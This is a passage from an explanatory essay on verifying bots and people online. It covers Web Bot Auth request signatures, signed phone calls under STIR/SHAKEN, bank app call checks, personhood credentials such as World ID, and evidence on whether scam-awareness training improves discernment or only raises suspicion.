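A bot's name is easy to copy, as the fake ChatGPT-User traffic showed, and network addresses are unreliable because cloud companies keep reassigning them. A protocol called Web Bot Auth identifies bots by a signature instead. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, proposed it in May 2025. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, took up the current draft in September 2026.

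*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an AI agent can sign its requests to websites. Suppose an agent wants to book a room on a hotel's site. It signs each request with its company's private key, as one would sign a provenance record, and the company publishes the matching public key on its own site. The signature covers the hotel site's name, the time, an expiry time and the address of the public key. The hotel's site fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. An impostor that copies the agent's name can't produce a matching signature without the private key.

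Someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). A stolen private key is a bigger problem because the protocol has no way to cancel it at once. The company can take down the matching public key, but other sites may accept requests signed with the stolen key until they refresh their copies of the public one.

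A valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at a particular web address. Meunier and Major write that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or "whether the Agent is benign". If the address is OpenAI's, the hotel knows whom it is dealing with, because it already knows OpenAI. But fraudsters can register a new address, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The hotel can then tell that today's visitor is the same as yesterday's and block that address, but the fraudsters can register another.

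Even a reputable company's signature doesn't identify the customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) explains that websites see the intermediary, not the user behind it. If Daniel's crew used a well-known agent to open accounts on the language app, the agent's requests would still have valid signatures. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a partial remedy, a hashed user ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent.

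### Which agents sign

In August 2025, Cloudflare listed ChatGPT agent among its first four signed agents (Lee, *The age of agents*). Amazon's service for running agents also signs its browser traffic, and Visa and Mastercard have built their schemes for shopping agents on the same protocol. But Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises site owners to keep checking network addresses (*Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*).

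Signing is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) lists four browsing agents that don't sign, including those in OpenAI's Atlas browser and Perplexity's Comet. The researchers also sent seven agents to a test site with Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots switched on. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identified itself, and the other six completed their tasks.

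The researchers had more success by watching how visitors behaved. Every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to whatever it clicked, while the 56 students who did the same tasks moved theirs continuously. Using this difference and others in typing and scrolling, the researchers detected all seven agents. However, none of the agents was trying to pass as human, and Wang and colleagues expect the differences to shrink.

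Meunier and Major are right that a site generally learns nothing from a missing signature, since most web requests don't have one. But if OpenAI signed every request from ChatGPT agent, an unsigned request in that agent's name would almost certainly be fake, even if no other company signed anything. The same would be true for any company that signed all its agents' requests, which Google doesn't yet do.

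Cloudflare also judges how bots behave. It defines a "verified" bot as one that declares itself honestly and doesn't abuse the trust it has earned. Lee and Elmore say in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that a bot that abuses this trust will lose its verified status. This covers some of what a signature leaves out, but it also gives one company a lot of power over which bots get in. Agent Community, a site about AI agents, calls verification quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else.

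### Identifiers with a record attached

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, an identifier that would provide more information than a signature. People dealing with that instance could look up information such as its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The paper compares this to aviation, where people can use an identifier to find information about one particular Boeing 747 and about other 747s. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where an AI system makes financial transactions or contacts people.

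An identifier could help against the fake "AI adviser", which neither disclosure nor a signature would stop. If complaints were attached to its identifier, a visitor could see them before investing. Its operators could get a new identifier after each fraud, though, so people would also have to be wary of an adviser with no history. Payment companies could refuse transfers arranged by an AI that has no identifier, which would discourage operators from going without one even if visitors never checked.

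### Signed phone calls in the United States

American phone companies have been running a much larger trial of verification. Under a framework called STIR/SHAKEN, the company where a call starts attaches a signed statement about the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call checks it. Large carriers have had to use it since 2021. The statement has three levels, called attestations:

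- A means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number.
- B means that it knows the customer but hasn't confirmed their right to the number.
- C means that it knows only where the call entered its network, as with many calls from abroad.

Calls often no longer have a signature when they arrive. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 54.8% of calls still had one, the highest share the company had seen and up from 38.0% eleven months earlier. TransNexus sells anti-robocall software, and its figures come from calls its customers received from other phone companies.

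Old equipment explains much of the gap. Signatures travel over internet-based networks, and a call that passes through an older network loses its signature, as the trade groups INCOMPAS and CCA (2025) complained to the regulator. In 2025, 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers was signed but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). Some of the loss may be deliberate. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus says it suspects that some companies route calls through old networks to hide that they signed them.

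### How many robocalls have a signature

The August figures also show the share of calls at each level that were robocalls. The last row is an estimate based on the other rows and the overall robocall rate of 3.2%.

| Signature on arrival | Share of all calls | Share of these that were robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| None | 45.2% | About 3.5% |

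Out of 100,000 calls, 3,200 were robocalls. About 540 of these were signed at level A, 220 at level B and 620 at level C, so roughly 1,380, or 43% of the robocalls, were signed. The three levels account for only 47.5% of all calls, although 54.8% were signed, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference. If the missing signed calls were like the others, about half of the robocalls would be signed.

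A missing signature therefore gives little warning of a robocall. Unsigned calls were only about 1.2 times as likely to be robocalls as signed ones, and less than half as likely as calls with a C. An A is somewhat reassuring, but the phone companies that award it earn money from the callers, as TRUSTe did from the websites it certified. Among the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls in their signed traffic, 71% of signed calls had an A. That figure had been 89.4% in September 2025, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

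These numbers measure robocalls, not fraud. A man who phones the woman himself and poses as her bank may not count as a robocaller, and if he uses his own number, his phone company can correctly give the call an A. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, concedes that authentication often does not let people "know who is calling". It has proposed that phone companies send a verified name with the call. Telecom Ramblings' *Beyond the Banners* explains that a phone could then no longer show only a tick for an A-level call.

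The FCC has also begun to police call signatures. A rule published in the Federal Register (2025) requires each phone company that must sign calls to choose the attestation level itself and use its own certificate, even if another firm does the signing. In May 2026 the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) proposed writing the three levels into the agency's rules and tightening the standards for them. Companies have a reason to check their customers because they can lose their authorisation to sign. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the system, reports that FCC orders led many companies to lose or gain authorisation in 2025.

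### Checking a call in the bank's app

A bank can help customers detect impersonators without waiting for the phone network to act. In 2023 the British bank Monzo added a call status to its app. A customer who gets a call from someone claiming to be Monzo can open the app to see whether the bank is really on the line. A caller who spoofs Monzo's number can't change what the app shows.

This makes a missing confirmation informative much sooner than a missing STIR/SHAKEN signature. Suppose that half of all calls in a bank's name are fake, and that fakes never pass the check. If 54.8% of the genuine calls arrive with a signature, an unsigned call is fake 69% of the time. If 85% arrive signed, as they do between the largest carriers, an unsigned call is fake 87% of the time. If the app confirms 99% of the bank's genuine calls, an unconfirmed call is fake 99% of the time. The bank can reach that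 level without another company's help, but it has to log every call, including those from contractors.

The customer has to remember the feature under pressure, just as she has to remember her bank's promise never to ask for a code. The caller may also tell her that the fraud team's calls don't show up in the app, and a caller who poses as the police avoids the check. Monzo could partly solve these problems by showing the call status on the transfer screen, where she would see it without having to look for it. No published trial seems to compare losses between customers with and without the feature, so its effect on fraud is unknown.

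### Proving that you are a person

Daniel claims only to be a man of that name, not a bank or ChatGPT, so no company can deny the claim. The app would instead have to ask its users for proof that they are people.

Adler and colleagues (2024) describe how this could work without giving up anonymity in *Personhood Credentials*. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which person. In one version, the woman would get and use hers like this:

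1. She goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows her passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before.
2. Her phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid credentials, without her name.
3. When she joins the language app, her phone proves that it holds the secret for one of the keys on the list, but not which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
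4. Her phone also combines the secret with the app's name to make a code. She always gets the same code on this app and a different one everywhere else, so the app can refuse her a second account.

The app never receives her name, and the issuer can't find out that she uses it. Two apps can't tell that they share a user by comparing their codes. Adler and colleagues require this to hold even if the issuer and the apps pool their records.

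The limit of one credential per person does more to stop impostors than the proof that the holder is human. A crew with five members could verify five accounts on the app instead of 500, and a member whose account the app has banned couldn't come back. But the limit applies to each issuer separately, so if the app accepts credentials from four issuers, each member might get four accounts. Like any "human" badge, the credential also doesn't stop a crew member from handing a verified account to a bot.

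### World ID and the EU wallet

World ID is the best-known attempt at such a credential. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes, converts the iris pattern into a code and compares it with earlier codes to check that the person has not already enrolled. The person can then prove to other services that they are a unique human without giving a name. About 12 million people had enrolled by spring 2025, when the company announced a trial with Tinder in Japan. Few dating apps could expect most of their users to be among them.

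Every European Union member state has to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and the largest online platforms will have to accept it from users who want to log in with it. The wallet is mainly for proving facts such as a name or an age, not for limiting people to one account. It could still hinder Daniel, because a match could ask him to prove his first name and that he is over 30. But a crew member over 30 who really is called Daniel would pass, even if the photographs are of someone else.

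Collins (2026) reports in *Keeping the internet authentic* that browser makers are working with Cloudflare to develop a protocol for verifying legitimate visits by people and AI agents.

### Exclusion, surveillance and rented credentials

People without a passport, a recent phone or an Orb nearby may be unable to get a credential. Adler and colleagues recommend several issuers that accept different kinds of evidence. This would let more people in but also loosen the limit of one credential per person, so an app has to choose between shutting out some real people and letting in more of Daniel's accounts.

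Critics also fear surveillance. Regulators and courts have mostly objected to how World ID collects data. Spain ordered the project to stop scanning in March 2024, Brazil barred it from paying people for scans in January 2025, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there. The company says it doesn't keep the photographs and splits the iris codes into pieces held by separate organisations. In 2024 a group of cryptographers warned that the EU wallet's planned signatures would let issuers and websites trace a person's activity by comparing records. A zero-knowledge proof would prevent this, so other personhood credentials need not share the wallet's weakness.

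The objection most relevant to impostors is that people can sell or lend their credentials. In 2023 the press reported that traders in China were selling verified World ID accounts for as little as $30. Adler and colleagues reply that each person has only one credential to sell, and that issuers can make credentials expire or ask holders to prove again that they are the same person. This would make selling less attractive and prevent a buyer from using the credential for long.

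Whether $30 is too cheap depends on how much a crew can do with a credential. In the earlier example, a crew made a profit of $10 per conversation and found one victim in every 20 conversations, or $200 per victim. If the app bans a credential as soon as a victim reports it, the crew needs a new one for each victim, but at $30 each it still keeps $170 per victim. To make the scam unprofitable, the price would have to rise above $200, or the app would have to catch the account well before the first victim reports it.

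### How many people would have to prove it

Once the honest bots on the language app have disclosed, the remaining accounts belong to 60 people and 10 impostors. The table shows what happens as more of the people get credentials, first if no impostor can get one and then if three of the ten rent one.

| People with a credential | Unverified account is an impostor (none rented) | Unverified account is an impostor (three rented) | Verified account is an impostor (three rented) |
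|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | – | – |
| One third | 20.0% | 14.9% | 13.0% |
| Half | 25.0% | 18.9% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 45.5% | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| 95% | 76.9% | 70.0% | 5.0% |

If no impostor has a credential, the lack of one becomes a reason for caution fairly early. Suppose there are 60 people and 10 impostors, each with one account. Once a third of the people have credentials, 20% of the unverified accounts are impostors. A user who stops replying at that level of risk would ignore all 50 unverified accounts, even though 40 belong to real people. Impostors make up most of the unverified accounts only when more than five in six people have credentials.

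Rented credentials do the most damage when few people are verified. If only a third of people are verified, a verified account is barely safer than an unverified one, and a user who trusted the badge would make the same mistake as Twitter users who trusted the blue tick.

An app could reach 95% quickly by making credentials compulsory, but it would lose everyone who can't or won't get one. EU law makes this harder to do with the wallet alone, because using the wallet is voluntary and services may not disadvantage people who don't have it. An app that wants only verified users would have to accept other proofs as well. But the law doesn't stop the woman from ignoring anyone who hasn't verified, and if enough users did the same, a voluntary credential would become hard to do without.

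## Teaching the public to spot impostors

Until most people on the language app have credentials, the woman has to judge strangers like Daniel for herself. Banks, employers and governments try to teach this with lists of warning signs, games and simulated phishing emails. Such training can help people tell real from fake, but it can also just make them suspicious of everyone.

### Learning to say no

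Suppose a trainee sorts ten fake messages and ten genuine ones. Before the course, she rejects six of the fakes and two of the genuine messages, so she gets 14 out of 20 right. Afterwards, she rejects nine of the fakes but also six of the genuine messages, so she gets 13 right. She catches more fakes mostly because she now rejects more messages of both kinds.

Researchers can notice this only if they test people on genuine messages as well as fakes. Many then calculate a score from signal detection theory, which separates skill from a habit of answering one way:

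d′ = z(share of fakes rejected) − z(share of genuine messages rejected)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who can't tell the messages apart scores 0, whether she rejects a tenth of them or nearly all. The trainee scores about 1.1 before the course and 1.0 after.

Suspicion can still be worthwhile if impostors are costly enough. With her new habits, the trainee would avoid three more of the language app's 10 impostors than before, but turn away 24 more of its 60 people. If a conversation with an impostor costs her $100 on average, as in the earlier example, she saves $300. That is $12.50 for each possible friend she turns away, which is a poor bargain for someone who joined to meet people.

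### Lists of warning signs

The usual advice is a list of warning signs. *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023) tested 1,000 Kenyans on 12 real text messages, eight from scammers and four from banks and phone companies. After the first six, half the participants read common tips, such as watching for spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN.

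In the second half of the test, people without tips recognised 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages. The tips raised recognition of scams by 8 percentage points but lowered recognition of genuine messages by 9, or by 7 among people who earned money for correct answers. Based on these averages, d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, barely changed, from 1.05 to 1.04. However, the participants who read the tips became more confident.

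The tips significantly reduced recognition of only two of the four genuine messages, and both contained one of the warning signs. The banks and phone companies were therefore partly to blame. A bank that puts shortened links in its texts makes its customers' training less useful.

In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) had 214 American adults judge 24 emails before training and 24 after it. Some participants read about common warning signs, and others also had to find them in three scam emails. Neither exercise made participants better at telling scams from genuine emails, and both made them more likely to call any email a scam.

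For *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024) tested 780 small-business owners in Nigeria on 20 fictional messages. IPA's *Evaluating Digital Fraud Prevention Methods for Small Businesses in Nigeria* reports that the longest training made owners 3.2 points more accurate on fake messages but 8% less accurate on real ones. Byrne and colleagues, however, found no statistically significant improvement on either kind, and warn that the study may have been too small to detect a modest one. Confidence rose in this study too, which could leave people worse off.

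### Games and interactive lessons

Training that includes practice has done better in some trials. *Training consumers to detect digital imposter scams* (DeLiema, Robb and Wendel, 2024) compared an interactive lesson with written tips and with unrelated material. The test had ten emails, websites and letters, half of them fake, and some people took it more than two weeks later. According to the Center for Retirement Research's *Yes, You Can be Trained to Detect Imposter Scams*, the interactive group was much more likely to spot the fakes and did not start to mistrust genuine messages. But Alberts and colleagues modelled their trial on earlier work by Robb and Wendel, so an interactive format doesn't guarantee success.

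In *ShieldUp!*, Roy, G and Mukherjee (2025) tested a phone game they had developed to teach players to recognise manipulation, such as false urgency or a caller's claim to authority. They randomly assigned 3,000 people in India to play it for about 15 minutes, to watch awareness videos and read safety tips, or to play an unrelated game. ShieldUp! players improved most at recognising scams, and the gain was still there 21 days later. They were also warier of genuine offers at first, but this had worn off by the 21-day follow-up.

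If people become less suspicious over time but remain just as good at spotting scams, the game has taught them discernment. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the study was designed to retest only the two groups that had received some scam education. Without retesting the third group, it is hard to know how much people's answers would have changed anyway.

Games about misinformation have faced the same doubt. In 2023 the psychologists Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed trials of games such as *Bad News* and concluded that players had become more likely to call any headline false, but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. Supporters of the games replied with a larger pooled analysis, which found that players did get better at telling them apart and did not become more doubtful in general. It also found that the games work better when players get feedback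 on practice answers.

### Phishing tests at a hospital

People who volunteer for a study pay attention to the training, but employees often don't, as Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. For eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. The link in each email opened a web page that showed only an error message to a randomly chosen control group and one of four kinds of training to everyone else.

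On average, employees in the training groups were 1.7 percentage points less likely to click on a fake email than those in the control group. Click rates varied far more from one email to another. In the control group, fewer than 2% clicked on a fake Outlook password notice, while 31% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy. How recently someone had completed the annual security course made no significant difference.

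More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fall for later emails than those who didn't, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which trained employees did no better than those who only got an email warning of consequences for clicking. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder.

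The hospital counted only clicks on links in fake messages. An employee who stopped opening links altogether would have had a perfect record, even if she missed a genuine message about a patient. The 1.7-point difference could therefore reflect better discernment, more suspicion of all messages, or both.

### Learning to recognise AI

Training people to recognise AI text has achieved little. Untrained people do roughly as well as chance, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a study in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. The text in that study came from GPT-3, and newer models write better. But Dibia also cites research in which people who wrote with AI every day recognised AI-written articles with high accuracy. Daily use of honest assistants might therefore make the woman better at recognising Daniel's prose, even if it also teaches her to expect a notice. However,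 a chat message would give her much less evidence than an article.

Recognising AI would not protect people from the fake "AI adviser", which is openly presented as AI. A trial closer to that case is reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, by the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator. More than 2,000 Canadians divided an imaginary $10,000 among six investments, which included genuine offers and scams. General guidance beforehand reduced the money put into scams by 10%. A simulated browser tool that flagged risky offers as people looked at them reduced it by 31%, though a real tool would first have to identify which offers were scams.

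Timing seems to matter in conversations too. In simulated scam calls, *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) found that a single warning raised suspicion only briefly. Warnings from an AI during the call kept suspicion higher in the later stages, when the caller applied pressure or asked for money. Daniel's crew waits three weeks, and by then the woman may have forgotten any warning she saw when she joined.

### What suspicion costs

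General suspicion also leads people to doubt what is real. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a news article about protests in California. Some saw it with the original press photograph and others with a closely matching AI image. Afterwards, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph without a credit said the picture was AI-generated, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI image without a label. Their answers were no better than guesses, and some probably were guesses, since participants had to say yes or no. When the real photograph credited the photographer, 42.9% still said it was AI-generated.

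People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 points less likely to ask for the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real, and they rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount. About 37 of every 100 readers who saw the version with the uncredited photograph signed up. If the belief caused the whole difference in demand, nearly five more per 100 would have signed up had nobody mistaken the photograph for AI.

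The belief that the picture was fake may not have caused the whole difference. Adena and colleagues couldn't randomly assign beliefs, and they asked about the picture after people had decided on the newsletter. Someone who disliked the article might have turned down the newsletter and then been more willing to call the picture fake. When the researchers used the randomly assigned labels to isolate the effect of the belief, perceived quality still fell, but the estimate for newsletter demand was too imprecise to show whether the belief reduced it.

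Doubt also helps people with something to hide. Because everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a liar can dismiss real evidence as fake, an advantage called the *liar's dividend*. Suppose one of Daniel's victims posts a genuine recording of a call with his operators, and the operators claim that an AI made it. A trainee who has learned to reject 60% of genuine messages may well believe the operators.

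Adena and colleagues didn't test such a denial, but their results suggest that people would be inclined to believe it. People already make the accusation casually. Dibia found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4% of 863 critical reviews of Amazon bestsellers, though some of these reviewers seemed to mean only that the writing was formulaic. Training should shrink the liar's dividend if it improves discernment, but increase it if it only makes people more suspicious.

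### Advice about cues and advice about actions

"Look for the lock" and "AI must say it is AI" both teach people a cue that supposedly distinguishes genuine from fake. Impostors can read the same advice and adapt, as phishers did by adding padlocks to their sites. People often keep giving the advice after it stops working. For example, the safety tips that Roy and colleagues gave their comparison group came from India's central bank, and the first was to check for a padlock before paying.

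Other advice teaches people to contact the organization themselves. For a text about an unpaid road toll, the FTC recommends contacting the toll agency through a number or website "you know is real". A customer who gets a call from her bank can hang up and dial the number on her card. Her new call goes to the bank, however convincing the first caller's voice or spoofed number was. She can do this without suspecting the caller. If the first call was genuine, she has lost a few minutes, whereas a customer who had only learned to say no would have ignored a real warning about her account.

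*Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written phishing emails, also recommends that training focus on checking and reporting messages, since personal details don't show that a message is genuine. Its participants often distrusted a request because a real one would have come through another channel, such as the company's internal portal. The study did not test any training.

The best evidence for teaching people what to do comes from a randomised trial in Uganda with 27,162 users of mobile money, a payment service that works on basic phones (Bird and Mazer, 2026, *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud*). The training group played a free audio game in which a couple who run a small business get calls from scammers. Players chose what the couple should do, heard the consequences and practised a routine called "Stop–Check–Act": pause, verify through a trusted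 channel, then refuse, leave or report.

GASA's *What Uganda’s IVR Trial Shows About Practice-Based Scam Prevention* reports that six to nine months later, 5.7% of trained users said they had lost money to fraud in the previous six months, compared with 7.1% of the control group. Trained users also saved more through mobile money and were 5.3 percentage points more likely to say it felt safer. General suspicion would probably have reduced both, although the trial did not test people on genuine messages. The losses are self-reported, and Bird and Mazer are summarising their own experiment.

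| Trial | What it taught | Effect on fakes | Effect on genuine messages | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubilay and colleagues | Cues | Recognised 8 points more often | Recognised 7–9 points less often | Same session |
| Alberts and colleagues | Cues | More often called scams | More often called scams | Same session |
| Roy and colleagues | Manipulation techniques | Recognised more often | Recognised less often at first, but not later | 21 days |
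| Ho and colleagues | Mostly cues | Clicked 1.7 points less often | Not measured | Over 8 months |
| Bird and Mazer | An action | Victims down from 7.1% to 5.7% | Not measured, but use of the service rose | 6–9 months |

None of these trials compares the two kinds of advice directly. The Ugandan game took 18 minutes on average and the Kenyan tips about one, so the game's better result could be due to the practice or to teaching people what to do. Bird and Mazer sent text reminders to people who hadn't played the game, with no significant effect on their ability to handle fraud. Telling people what to do may therefore achieve little unless they practise it. A direct test would give one group a version of the game that teaches cues and another group a version that teaches actions, then send both groups genuine and fake messages.

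Calling a known number also has limits. It works against someone posing as a real person or company, but there is no known number to call about Daniel. For that situation, the FTC advises against sending money to anyone you haven't met in person, which protects the woman equally well whether Daniel is a bot or a human fraudster. Whoever runs the fake "AI adviser" can answer the company's phone, so an investor would need to check the company with someone else, such as a financial regulator.

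### Whether to say that silence proves nothing

A campaign that tells people "AI must say it is AI" could add "but a missing notice doesn't prove you're talking to a person". This short addition would make the message more accurate, so campaigns should probably include it.

The warning might not change much by itself, since many of Pennycook and colleagues' participants read a similar explanation and still assumed that someone had verified the unstamped headlines. If people did heed the warning, they could become suspicious of every silent account, and on the language app most of those belong to real people. The warning would be more useful if it also told people what to do, for example: "Some bots won't tell you what they are. Don't send money to anyone you haven't met, even if they seem human."

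An app could test this by showing new users one of three messages: the rule alone, the rule with the warning about silence, or the rule with both the warning and the action. It would have to measure how users respond to real people as well as to undisclosed bots. *Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* (Barasa, 2026), a registered trial in Kenya, will measure responses to both genuine and fraudulent text messages, though it concerns perceptions of fraud rather than AI notices.
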